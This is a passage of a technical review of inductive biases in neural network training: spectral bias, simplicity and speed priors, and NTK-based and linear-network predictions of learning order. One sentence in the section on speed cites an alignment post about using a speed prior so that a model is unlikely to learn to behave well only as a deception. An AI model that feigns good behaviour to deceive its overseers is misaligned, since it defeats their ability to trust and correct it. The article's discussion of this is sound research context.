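# Inductive biases in neural network training: which patterns are learned first, and why

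## What an inductive bias is, and what "frequency" and "speed" mean

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning algorithm choose one function over others that fit its training data equally well. Every algorithm that generalises from examples has one, because a finite set of examples never determines what to do with other inputs. In artificial neural networks the bias is mostly implicit, meaning that it comes from the network's layout, the random numbers it starts with and the procedure that adjusts them, rather than from a written rule. Researchers study it because it governs how a network behaves on inputs outside its training data.

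The word "bias" is neutral here. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the training examples. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, a 2025 review that quotes this definition, presents it as a formal answer to David Hume's problem of induction, which asks what justifies inferring unobserved cases from observed ones. The review also credits Mitchell with proving that a learner without such a basis can do no better than memorise.

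### The parts of a training run

The training data are pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), where each x is an input, such as an image or a number, and each y is the desired output. The target function is the rule the network should learn. The pairs are samples of this function, sometimes with noise.

A neural network is a function, f(x; θ), where θ stands for its adjustable parameters, or weights. Large networks have billions of them. The architecture is the fixed plan for how the weights act on an input. It specifies how many layers there are, which units connect to which, and what simple nonlinear function (the "activation") each unit applies. For a given architecture, each setting of θ gives one function, though many settings can give the same one.

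The loss measures how badly the network currently fits the data. A common choice is the mean squared error,

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ|²,

which is zero when the network reproduces every training output exactly. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and moves the parameters a little way downhill: θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

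The optimiser is the rule that turns slopes into steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples and steps directly down it. Adam also rescales the step for each parameter separately. Muon works on whole weight matrices and equalises the singular values of each update, which are the amounts by which it stretches its different input directions.

### Why the data cannot settle what is learned

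The loss contains no term for inputs outside the data set. Consider two functions on the interval from 0 to 1, sin(2πx), which completes one cycle, and sin(2π·5x), which completes five. At x = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, both take the values 0, 1, 0 and −1, so a network that had learned either function from those four points would have zero loss. But at x = 0.125, halfway between two samples, the first function is about 0.71 and the second is about −0.71. They also have opposite signs at the other halfway points.

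In signal processing, such pairs are called aliases. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) defines exact aliases as distinct features that agree, up to a constant multiple, on all the sampled points. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) gives the general rule that on n evenly spaced points, a wave of frequency k coincides with one of frequency k + n, so infinitely many functions fit the data. With four points, for example, frequencies 1, 5, 9 and 13 all coincide. With more points, aliases are further apart in frequency, but they still exist. Eight evenly spaced points would distinguish frequency 1 from frequency 5, but not from frequency 9.

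Something other than the data therefore has to decide, and a very small learner shows how. Let it build functions of the form

f(x) = w₁β₁ sin(2πx) + w₅β₅ sin(2π·5x),

where the designer fixes w₁ and w₅ in advance and training adjusts only β₁ and β₅. Any setting in which the two amplitudes w₁β₁ and w₅β₅ add up to 1 fits all four points perfectly. Gradient descent started from β₁ = β₅ = 0 arrives at the fitting solution with the smallest β₁² + β₅², and in that solution the slow wave has amplitude

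w₁² / (w₁² + w₅²).

This is the two-wave case of a formula that *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* derives for any number of aliases. If w₁ and w₅ are equal, the learner gives each wave half the amplitude and predicts 0 at x = 0.125. If w₅ is a fifth of w₁, the slow wave gets 25/26 of the amplitude, about 0.96, and the learner appears to have found a slow sine wave in the data. The four data points are the same in both cases. The weights act as a prior in favour of low frequencies and must be set before any data arrive.

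Setting w₅ to zero would rule out the fast wave, whereas making it small only puts the fast wave at a disadvantage. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls the first a restriction bias and the second a soft inductive bias. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position of an image, has a restriction bias because its layout forces it to treat a pattern the same way wherever the pattern appears. Wilson's running example of a soft bias is a high-order polynomial, Σⱼ cⱼxʲ, trained with an added penalty Σⱼ γʲcⱼ², where γ is greater than 1, so that coefficients on higher powers of x are penalized more heavily. Given points on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit perfectly, but the straight line incurs the lowest penalty, and the higher powers stay available in case later data require them. Wilson prefers soft biases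 because a restricted model cannot recover if the restriction turns out to be wrong.

### Common, early and final functions

Talk of what a network "prefers" runs together three questions with potentially different answers.

A network with randomly drawn weights computes some function even before training. Some functions correspond to a large share of the possible weight settings and appear often, while others almost never appear. The probabilities of drawing each function form the prior over functions, which depends on the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights, but not on the optimiser.

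One can also ask which patterns a network learns first. This concerns the course of training, so it requires a measure of time, usually the number of training steps. In some settings, researchers can calculate the order in advance from the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another.

One can also ask which function the network computes at the end of training. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this final predictor from the random network's prior and lists what can make the two differ: data preprocessing, architecture, initialisation, optimiser, batching, explicit regularisation (penalties such as Wilson's) and training time. Training may preserve, distort or erase the network's initial preference.

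The final function can favour one pattern even if that pattern was not learned first, as the two-wave learner shows. Its waves are indistinguishable on the four sample points, so gradient descent raises both amplitudes together, in the fixed ratio w₁² to w₅², throughout training. Neither wave is learned first, yet the final function leans heavily towards the slow wave when w₅ is small. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the opposite case with a network that fits sin(x) + sin(2x). Its output is close to sin(x) early in training and close to the full sum later. The learning order is pronounced but does not affect the final result, because fitting the data requires both parts. Order does affect the result if training stops before the network has learned the parts that take longer. It may also affect the network's internal representations. *Representation biases*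 (2025) holds that the features a network learns first tend to dominate these representations, though learning order does not fully account for the dominance.

A separate dispute is over where the preferences come from. *Deep lifts* (2026) sorts the literature into work on architecture-induced and optimiser-induced bias. People long judged optimisers mainly by how quickly they lowered the loss, which is reasonable when the loss has a single minimum that every sound method will reach. The loss of a neural network has many minima. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that choosing an optimiser therefore also means choosing a kind of solution, and that designers could use the optimiser to introduce a bias deliberately, much as they now use architecture.

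### What "frequency" refers to

Fourier analysis represents a function as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves make up its broad, gradual shape and high-frequency waves its rapid wiggles. Frequency bias is a network's tendency to fit the slowly varying parts of a target function before the rapidly varying ones. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) calls this spectral bias and describes it as a tendency to favour functions that "vary globally without local fluctuations". Xu and colleagues call it the frequency principle. A more exact statement uses the residual, the difference between the network's current output and the target. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the low-frequency components of the residual decay to zero much faster than the high-frequency ones.

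Learning low frequencies before high ones is a property of the learner, not of approximation in general. Xu and colleagues point out that the Jacobi method, a classical iterative scheme for solving equations, removes high-frequency error first.

For images, "frequency" can mean two things. Image frequency (or spatial frequency) is the rate at which brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A uniformly grey picture has only frequency zero, and a sharp edge adds high frequencies. Frequency bias concerns what Xu and colleagues call response frequency, the rate at which the network's output changes as its input changes. For a classifier of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the input is a point in 784-dimensional space, and the response frequency describes how quickly the label varies as that point moves.

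The frequency of an image and the frequency of the function that classifies it can differ by any amount. Suppose a classifier sees only uniformly grey pictures and has to answer "yes" for the darkest shade, "no" for the next, "yes" for the one after, and so on. Every picture has the lowest possible image frequency, but the function from picture to answer oscillates as fast as it can. Photographs of finely striped cloth, on the other hand, are full of high image frequencies. If they all get the label "cloth", and the output changes only gradually as a photograph is blended into a picture of something else, the function has almost no high frequencies.

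*Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021) distinguishes "function frequency" from "image frequency". *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) says the two are widely confused. According to that paper, networks learn low function frequencies before high ones, but the image frequencies they learn first depend on the data set and need not be low.

"Frequency" can also mean how often something happens, as in "'the' is a frequent word". "Occurrence rate" is a clearer name for how often a pattern appears in the training data. The distinction matters because a high occurrence rate could produce what looks like frequency bias. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for a science of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks simply favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that nature, or the way people collect data, supplies mostly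 patterns that vary slowly and have simple statistics. If so, the apparent preference for smoothness would come from the data sets. Distinguishing the explanations requires data in which slowly varying patterns are not also the most common, such as a rapidly varying pattern that occurs often alongside a slowly varying one that is rare.

### What "speed" refers to

A network learns one pattern faster than another if it needs fewer training steps to learn the first. Rahaman and colleagues use "speed" in this sense when they describe spectral bias as a "frequency-dependent learning speed".

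Speed bias is a preference for functions that, once training has found them, take few computational steps to turn an input into an output. The idea interests some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The post *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* discusses imposing this preference on training, in the hope of making it very unlikely that a model learns to behave well only as a deception.

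A function can be quick to run but hard to learn. The parity function takes a string of bits and reports whether the number of ones is even or odd. For 30 bits, this takes only 29 pairwise comparisons. Yet Xu and colleagues report that networks generalise badly on parity, which they attribute to its high frequencies. Evidence about learning speed is therefore not evidence for speed bias.

An ordinary feedforward network sends every input through all of its layers, so its running time is the same whichever function it has learned. Any speed bias would therefore have to involve a different way of counting steps, such as counting only the layers that do substantial computation.

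### Simplicity bias and its many measures

Simplicity bias is a preference for functions that are simple by some stated measure. Frequency bias is one kind, if "simple" means slowly varying, and speed bias is another, if it means requiring only a short computation. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) lists other candidates from the literature: dependence on only a few directions in the input, interactions among only a few variables at a time, low-order polynomials, and low-rank internal representations (ones that occupy few independent dimensions).

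These measures need not agree, and parity is again the standard case. One common measure, sensitivity, counts how many single-bit changes to an input would alter the output. For a function f of n bits at the input x it is

s(f, x) = the number of positions i at which flipping xᵢ changes f(x).

A function that copies the first bit has sensitivity 1 on every input. Parity has sensitivity n on every input, because flipping any bit changes whether the number of 1s is even or odd. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) notes that no function of n bits can have higher sensitivity, so parity is as complex as possible by this measure.

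By description length, however, parity is simple. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and a program for parity is very short: "return the parity of the inputs". *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* (2026) points out that this length grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, which is the length needed to state that number. But parity depends on all its inputs jointly and can't be written as a sum of functions that each use fewer of them. Conversely, a weighted sum of a thousand inputs with arbitrary weights involves no interactions, but its description has to list every weight.

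The claim that networks prefer simple functions is not well defined until the measure of simplicity is specified. Even measures that sound alike can apply to different things. Distributional simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple statistics of the data first, starting with averages, then correlations between pairs of variables, then more complex dependencies. Like frequency bias, it describes an order of learning, but *Position* stresses that neither is a straightforward generalisation of the other, because frequency bias concerns the Fourier decomposition of the learned function, while distributional simplicity bias concerns the statistical moments of the data.

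Description length is perhaps the most general measure of simplicity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as the search for the shortest two-part message, in which one part describes the function and the other describes whatever the function fails to predict in the data. With few examples, a crude function that leaves some errors gives the shorter message. As examples accumulate, the errors take longer to describe, until a more complex function makes the whole message shorter. On this view, how simple a solution the learner favours depends on how much data it has. The learner can favour a shortcut feature (one that predicts the label in training but fails under changed conditions) when data is scarce, then abandon it when there is more data.

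The drawback is that no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given function, so any practical measurement has to use a substitute. Wilson uses the size of the compressed model file, which gives an upper bound on the program's length. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) instead fits a polynomial to the network and uses the polynomial's effective degree, on the grounds that compression-based measures are hard to evaluate for neural functions and rarely give an objective one can train on. Parity is again as complex as possible by this measure, because it is the product of all its inputs when the bits are written as 1 and −1.

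## Predicting the order of learning from kernel eigenvalues

For a sufficiently wide network trained on squared error, the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) at the start of training show how fast each part of the error will shrink, and therefore the order of learning.

### From gradient descent to a rate for each mode

The quantity to follow is the residual r, whose entry for training example i is rᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ. Take the loss to be L = ½ Σᵢ rᵢ², which differs from the mean squared error only by a constant factor. Under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the parameters move as

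dθ/dt = −∇L = −Σⱼ rⱼ ∇f(xⱼ; θ).

The targets stay put, so each residual changes exactly as the output does. By the chain rule,

drᵢ/dt = ∇f(xᵢ; θ) · dθ/dt = −Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ rⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ; θ) · ∇f(xⱼ; θ).

In matrix form the equation is dr/dt = −Kr, where K is the NTK. The entry Kᵢⱼ is large when the parameter changes that raise the output on example j also raise it on example i.

As it stands, every example's error depends on every other's. Eigenvectors separate them. An eigenvector vₘ is a pattern of errors across the training set that K rescales without altering its shape, so that Kvₘ = λₘvₘ. Let cₘ be the amount of this pattern in the residual. If K is constant, then dcₘ/dt = −λₘcₘ, and

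cₘ(t) = cₘ(0) exp(−λₘt).

Each eigenvector thus defines a mode, a component of the target that the network learns at its own rate. A mode's error falls to a fraction ε of its starting value in time ln(1/ε)/λₘ. Falling to 5% takes about 3/λₘ, because ln 20 is about 3. A mode with half the eigenvalue takes twice as long for any ε.

An example with two training inputs shows why this favours smooth functions. Suppose the inputs are similar, and K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. The eigenvector (1, 1) has eigenvalue 1.9 and represents the error that the two examples share. The eigenvector (1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.1 and represents the difference between their errors. Training therefore removes the shared error 19 times as fast as the difference. A slowly varying target gives neighbouring inputs similar outputs, so it lies mostly in the shared directions, whereas a rapidly varying target depends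 on differences between neighbours.

Real training takes finite steps, each of which multiplies cₘ by (1 − ηλₘ), where η is the learning rate. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, note that η must stay below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, or the fastest mode becomes unstable. With η near this limit, mode m needs on the order of λ_max/λₘ steps. Raising η within the limit speeds up all the slow modes but barely changes their relative speeds.

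### When the kernel stays fixed

The exponential solution requires a constant K, but K depends on θ, and training changes θ. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the NTK in 2018 and showed that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, provided that the sums in each layer are divided by the square root of the width. Each weight then changes by a vanishing amount, but together these changes still affect the output. In this kernel regime, the network behaves like a model that is linear in its parameters but nonlinear in its inputs. In the same limit, K no longer depends on the random weights drawn at the start.

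Existing guarantees for finite networks require enormous widths. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, use a theorem by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues for two-layer networks with the ReLU activation, max(0, z). The theorem guarantees the decay law, up to a small error and with high probability, if the width grows at least as the seventh power of the number of training examples. For the 1,001 points in their circle experiments, that factor alone is about 10²¹. The networks they trained had 4,000 hidden units, or 256 in each layer, so the proof doesn't cover them. The case for applying the law to networks of practical size therefore rests on how well its predictions match the experimental results.

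Training only the output layer keeps the kernel exactly constant at any width, because the output is then linear in the trained parameters. Macià and Nakamura (2026), in *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases*, analyse such a model for a single input between 0 and 1. The model is a straight line plus a sum of ReLU functions, one switching on at each point z with a trained weight ψ(z). The slope of a ReLU jumps at its switching point, so differentiating the sum twice recovers the weights, and the only weights that reproduce a target g are ψ = g″. For the target sin(kx), the weights have amplitude k². The same identity implies that each eigenfunction u of the kernel satisfies λu″″ = u, so the eigenvalues fall roughly as 1/k⁴, and doubling the frequency multiplies the learning time by about 16. Training the first layer as well gives a different kernel and a milder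 frequency bias.

### Evenly spread data on a circle

Basri and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for two-layer ReLU networks in which training adjusts the first layer and the output weights stay fixed. Their inputs are spread evenly over a unit circle or sphere. The kernel then depends only on the angle between two inputs, so rotating the whole data set leaves it unchanged. On a circle, this symmetry makes the eigenvectors sine and cosine waves of whole-number frequency. On higher-dimensional spheres, they are spherical harmonics, the counterparts of those waves. The eigenvalues shrink as the frequency rises, which accounts for frequency bias.

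For a network whose units include bias terms, the eigenvalues on the circle are

λ₁ = 1/π² + 1/8,

λₖ = (k² + 1) / (π²(k² − 1)²) for even k ≥ 2,

λₖ = 1/(π²k²) for odd k ≥ 3.

(A bias term is a constant that a unit adds to its input before applying the activation. It is unrelated to inductive bias.) Both general formulas approach 1/(π²k²) at high frequencies, so learning time grows as k². By this rule, if frequency 1 takes 100 steps, frequency 10 takes about 10,000. With the exact eigenvalues, learning time rises more steeply from frequency 1, because λ₁ contains the extra 1/8.

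| Frequency | Steps by the k² rule | Steps from the exact eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | about 400 |
| 3 | 900 | about 2,000 |
| 5 | 2,500 | about 5,600 |
| 10 | 10,000 | about 21,700 |
| 30 | 90,000 | about 200,000 |

Between frequencies 3 and 30, where the extra term plays no part, the exact ratio is very close to 100.

To test the prediction, Basri and colleagues trained networks on one wave at a time and counted the epochs (passes through the data) until the error fell to 5% of its original value. The number of epochs grew with the frequency k as k^1.94 for both a two-layer network with bias terms and a network with five hidden layers, and as k^2.11 for a network with ten hidden layers and skip connections. The deeper networks trained at close to the predicted rate even though the circle was placed at a random orientation in a 30-dimensional space. Very low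 frequencies took slightly longer than the theory predicts, which the researchers attributed to the initial weights.

In an illustration from the same paper, a network fitting the sum of two waves, of frequencies 4 and 14, matched the lower-frequency wave after 50 epochs and the whole function only after about 22,000. The ratio is about 440, while the k² rule gives about 12. The illustration doesn't use the same error threshold for both times, so it shows the order of learning but doesn't measure the rate.

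Learning time rises more steeply with frequency k when the input has more coordinates. For d coordinates, the eigenvalues fall as 1/kᵈ, so learning time should grow as kᵈ. On an ordinary sphere, where d = 3, the measured exponents ranged from 2.74 to 3.13. With ten coordinates, doubling a high frequency would multiply the learning time by about 1,000.

### Why two-layer networks without bias terms miss odd frequencies

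Basri and colleagues found that a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms cannot represent any odd frequency of 3 or higher, however wide it is. Earlier theoretical work had left out bias terms as a harmless simplification.

This is because a unit without a bias term computes max(0, w·x), which equals half of w·x plus half of |w·x|. On the circle, w·x is a wave of frequency 1. Its absolute value is the same at opposite points, so it contains only even frequencies. Waves of odd frequency change sign between opposite points, so the only odd frequency that a sum of these units can produce is 1, which comes from the w·x term. A bias term breaks the symmetry between opposite points, which lets the units produce higher odd frequencies such as 3, 5 and 7.

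Basri and colleagues fitted a 2,000-unit network without bias terms to 51 points from cos(3θ) by solving for its output weights. The network matched every point using only even frequencies, but it was badly wrong between the points. Gradient descent on the odd waves failed to fit even the training points. Only shallow networks have this gap in the frequencies. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) found numerically that the kernel of a ten-layer network includes all frequencies even without bias terms.

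### Uneven data and deeper networks

Real data do not spread evenly. The 2020 paper allows the density of training points, p, to differ from one stretch of the circle to another while staying constant within each. Inside such a stretch, an eigenfunction u of the kernel obeys

u″ = −(constant × p/λ) u.

This equation describes a wave whose squared frequency is proportional to p/λ. Each eigenfunction therefore has a local frequency proportional to √p, so it oscillates faster where data are denser. A wave of frequency k in a region of density p has an eigenvalue proportional to p/k², so its learning time is proportional to k²/p. Basri and colleagues proved that, for a wave spanning the whole circle, the total learning time grows at most as k²/p*, up to logarithmic factors, where p* is the lowest density on the circle.

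Basri and colleagues' experiment used three regions with densities in the ratio 1:2:4. A two-layer network learned a sine wave in these regions at speeds with median ratios of 1:1.96:3.89. On the sphere, where the corresponding law is a conjecture, the fit was looser. When one hemisphere had two, three or four times the density of the other, the speed ratios were 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99. They suspect that experiments on the sphere are more sensitive to how the points happen to fall.

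In this setting, networks learn low frequencies faster even when the data density is the same everywhere. Density is one form of occurrence rate, so the bias towards slow variation cannot arise only because slowly varying patterns are common in data. Higher density also speeds up learning, and can offset the effect of frequency. A network takes about as long to learn a wave of frequency 10 in a region with 100 times the data as it does to learn a wave of frequency 1 in the sparse region.

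The interaction also complicates early stopping, the practice of ending training before the network fits noise. Basri and colleagues give an example with a slow wave, a fast wave and data concentrated on one side of the circle. The network fitted the slow wave on the sparse side only after 40 epochs, by which time it had fitted most of the fast wave on the dense side. If the fast wave were noise, no stopping time would let the network fit the slow wave everywhere without also fitting most of the noise on the dense side.

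In the fully connected networks examined, the eigenvalues fell more slowly at low frequencies when the network was deeper. A deep network, unlike a shallow one, should therefore learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5. At high frequencies, the eigenvalues fell at the same rate for every depth, about 1/k² on the circle and 1/k³ on the sphere, where k is the frequency. Adding layers thus weakens the bias among low and middle frequencies but doesn't change how learning time grows at high frequencies.

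The Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − z‖), is a standard measure of similarity that depends only on the distance between two inputs. For inputs spread evenly on a sphere, Geifman and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* that it has the same eigenfunctions as the NTK of a fully connected ReLU network, and that its eigenvalues fall at the rate 1/kᵈ, as those of a two-layer network do. In numerical tests, the eigenvalues of a six-layer network fell at this rate too. With the Gaussian kernel, exp(−c‖x − z‖²), learning time grows exponentially with frequency, so a ReLU network is much less biased against fast variation. Geifman and colleagues use these results to explain an earlier finding that networks fit randomly mislabelled data about as quickly as the Laplace kernel, and far more quickly than the Gaussian.

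### Frequency bias as a preference for principal modes

All the results above assume inputs on a circle or sphere, where waves are the natural components. Combette and colleagues (August 2026) argue that training favours the principal modes of the data set, the patterns along which its examples vary most, and that the preference for low frequencies is a special case of this.

Combette and colleagues study fully connected networks in the limit of infinite width and then infinite depth, with smooth, bounded activations such as tanh or sine. For most spreads of the initial weights and biases, such deep networks lose information about their inputs. In one regime all inputs end up looking alike after many layers, and in another every pair ends up equally similar, however close the two inputs were at the start. At a critical setting between these regimes, similarities between inputs survive. Combette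 and colleagues prove that the NTK then becomes proportional to the correlation matrix of the network's outputs, which measures how similar the outputs are for each pair of inputs. If the inputs are not too large, this matrix stays close to the correlation matrix of the inputs themselves, so the first patterns the network learns are close to those that principal component analysis would rank highest.

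To see how this can change the order, suppose that a fixed first layer turns a single number x into many features of the form sin(wx + b), a version of the Fourier input features that engineers use to influence frequency bias. The values of w come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The eigenvalue for frequency ω is then proportional to

exp(−(ω − μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/2σ²).

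When μ is zero, the eigenvalue is largest at frequency zero and falls as frequency increases, which is the usual bias toward low frequencies. When μ is well away from zero, the peak moves to μ. For example, with μ = 10 and σ = 2, the network should learn frequency 10 first. Frequencies 5 and 15 should take about 23 times as long, and frequency 1 about 25,000 times as long.

This case is a calculation from the kernel and has not yet been tested directly in training. Combette and colleagues found numerical support for the proportionality between the kernel and the correlation matrix. The two had nearly identical eigenvalues and eigenvectors in sine networks 128 layers deep and 256 units wide, with orthogonal initial weight matrices (which preserve lengths and angles).

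Unlike the circle results, the account applies to any data set but not to ReLU networks. In its simplest form, it assumes that the network passes on the similarities between its inputs unchanged. That form can't explain the 1/k² law, because the correlation between two raw points on a circle is the cosine of the angle between them, which contains only frequency 1. Every higher frequency in the kernel that Basri and colleagues analysed comes from the network's nonlinearity. Both the data and the architecture therefore shape the eigenvectors, and how much each contributes depends on how much the network changes the similarities between inputs.

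### How to make a prediction

The same procedure works for any data set small enough to decompose.

1. Compute the kernel. Take n training inputs, calculate the gradient of the untrained network's output with respect to all its parameters for each one, and fill an n × n matrix with the dot products. Averaging over several random initialisations reduces the noise. For a fully connected ReLU network with inputs scaled to unit length, the Laplace kernel is a cheap stand-in, though its eigenvalues are not identical.
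2. Decompose the matrix into eigenvectors and eigenvalues with a standard numerical routine.
3. Project the target. Subtract the untrained network's outputs from the target values and take the dot product of the result with each eigenvector. This gives the size of cₘ(0) for each mode.
4. Discard the modes in which the target has almost no component and rank the others by eigenvalue, largest first. The predicted loss at time t is ½ Σₘ cₘ(0)² exp(−2λₘt), which one can compare with the first stretch of a real training run.

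The projection matters because a mode's initial size affects how long its error takes to become negligible. The error in mode m falls to a fixed threshold τ after time ln(|cₘ(0)|/τ)/λₘ. Suppose the target on the circle is cos θ + 0.1 cos 10θ and τ is 5% of the larger wave's amplitude. The cos 10θ error only has to halve, so it takes about 50 times as long as the cos θ error to reach τ, rather than the 217 times that the eigenvalues alone would give. The eigenvalue still has the larger effect because the time depends only logarithmically on amplitude.

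A pattern that a person sees as a single unit may also spread over several eigenfunctions. Basri and colleagues projected sin(14x) onto the eigenfunctions for a circle with three regions of different data density, and found three separate peaks, one for each region. The peak for the sparsest region had the smallest eigenvalue, so it determined when the network would finish learning the wave. A network can therefore learn the same pattern at different times in different regions.

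### Where the prediction fails

The eigenvectors describe errors only on the training points. Even if a mode's error vanishes as predicted, the network may behave badly between those points, as did the network that matched cos(3θ) with even frequencies.

In a narrow network, K depends on the random initial weights and then drifts during training, and depth makes this worse. Combette and colleagues found that with independent Gaussian initial weights, the kernel visibly deviates from the infinite-width theory once the number of layers approaches the number of units per layer. Orthogonal initial weights suppress the leading part of this deviation. Averaging the kernel over initialisations, as in the first step, removes the random variation but not the drift.

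Other losses change the equation. For two-class cross-entropy, the outputs obey df/dt = −K(q − y), where q is the list of predicted probabilities and y holds labels of 0 or 1. Because q is nonlinear in f, the modes no longer evolve independently, and none of them follows a single exponential. The ordering may still hold. When Basri and colleagues turned each wave on the circle into a two-class problem and trained with cross-entropy, the number of iterations needed grew as k^2.34, a little faster than for squared error. Switching the optimiser to Adam or Muon also changes the derivation from its first line, because neither moves the parameters along −∇L.

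The prediction fails most seriously when the network's internal features change substantially during training. In this feature-learning regime, the kernel's eigenvectors rotate, so training no longer follows the modes computed at the start. When these results appeared, researchers already disagreed about how far ordinary networks depart from the kernel regime. The 2020 paper by Basri and colleagues cites evidence that kernel models perform somewhat worse than ordinary nonlinear networks, which suggests that the fixed kernel misses part of what those networks learn. Recomputing K at a few checkpoints shows directly whether its leading eigenvectors have rotated. If they have, the initial ranking applies only to the early part of the run.

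## Predicting the order when features are learned one at a time

Linear networks that start with small weights learn one mode at a time. The initial kernel predicts the order poorly, but a different formula gives it. The time before each mode is learned depends mainly on how strong that mode is in the data.

### How the initial weights set the regime

The smallest two-layer network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and computes f(x) = abx, where a and b are its weights. Let the target be y = λx, with x² equal to 1 on average. (Here λ is the strength of a pattern in the data, not an eigenvalue of the kernel.) Under gradient flow on half the squared error,

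da/dt = b(λ − ab) and db/dt = a(λ − ab).

The product θ = ab is the strength of the pattern in the network, and training should bring it to λ. By the product rule,

dθ/dt = (a² + b²)(λ − θ).

The factor a² + b² is this network's NTK. If it stayed constant, the error would decay exponentially, as in the kernel regime. Whether it stays nearly constant depends on the initial weights, because gradient flow conserves a² − b², as Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) point out in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. If λ is 1 and the weights start at a = 10 and b = 0, they finish near 10 and 0.1, and the kernel moves only from 100 to 100.02. If both weights start at about 0.03 instead, so that θ is 0.001, the kernel grows from 0.002 to 2. Learning is then slow at first, because the kernel is tiny, and speeds up as the weights grow.

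Larger networks behave similarly. With large initial weights, small relative changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the hidden units respond to inputs much as they did before training. With small initial weights, the features have to grow, in directions that depend on the target. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) describes inductive biases as much harder to characterise in this second case, called the feature-learning regime. The change from one regime to the other is gradual, and it also depends on the network's width and the balance of weights between layers.

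### The two-layer linear network

Saxe and colleagues solved the training dynamics of a network that computes W₂W₁x, with no activation function. The product W₂W₁ is a single matrix, so the second layer adds nothing to what the network can represent, but it changes how the network learns because each layer's gradient contains the other's weights.

The data enter through the input–output correlation matrix, in which each entry is the average product of one input and one output. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its singular value λ measures how strongly the two patterns are linked. In a data set of living things and their properties, for example, a strong mode might link the division between plants and animals to the many properties that distinguish them, and a weaker mode might separate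 birds from fish.

If θ is the strength of a mode in the network's own map, then

dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ).

This equation rests on several assumptions, each of which removes a complication:

- Linear layers make the whole network a single matrix, so the modes describe everything it computes.
- Gradient flow replaces discrete steps with a differential equation.
- Whitened inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The input–output correlations then contain everything about the data that affects training.
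- Aligned initial weights give each mode its own direction among the hidden units, at right angles to the others. Training preserves this arrangement, so the modes don't compete.
- Balanced initial weights have a = b in every mode, which reduces two equations to one. Conservation of a² − b² keeps them balanced, and small random weights are close to balanced anyway.

The original equation has an extra factor of 2 on the right. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, drop it by rescaling time, which doubles every learning time but leaves the ratios alone. In this form the solution from an initial strength θ₀ is

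θ(t) = λ / (1 + (λ/θ₀ − 1)e^(−λt)).

The curve is S-shaped. While θ is small it grows like e^(λt), and it levels off as it approaches λ. It reaches half its final strength at

t = ln(λ/θ₀ − 1)/λ.

With θ₀ = 0.001, three modes follow this timetable:

| λ | Time to 10% of final strength | Time to 50% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 0.2 | 15.5 | 26.5 | 37.5 |

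Between times 9 and 15, the network computes the two stronger modes and very little of the third, so the loss is nearly flat. The third mode has been growing since time zero, but it started so small that its growth hardly affects the output.

On the same data, a one-layer linear model, whose kernel is fixed, obeys dθ/dt = λ − θ. Every mode therefore reaches half its final strength at time 0.69, whatever its λ, and the loss falls smoothly from the first step. With a fixed kernel, the target affects learning times only through the logarithm of each mode's initial error. By contrast, in the two-layer network with small weights, a mode's strength in the target sets its growth rate, and a mode with a tenth of the strength takes roughly seven times as long (26.5 against 3.8).

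Small random weights are not exactly aligned, so Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations. The task had 32 inputs, each linked to 1,000 output features that came from a branching tree of categories. The formula reasonably approximated the learning curves of a linear network that started from small random weights, and of a network with tanh activation. The researchers cautioned that the agreement for tanh probably depends on the task.

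### Why training lingers near saddle points

A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the loss has zero slope but falls in some directions and rises in others. In the one-unit network, a = b = 0 is a saddle point. Increasing a and b together lowers the loss, while moving them in opposite directions raises it.

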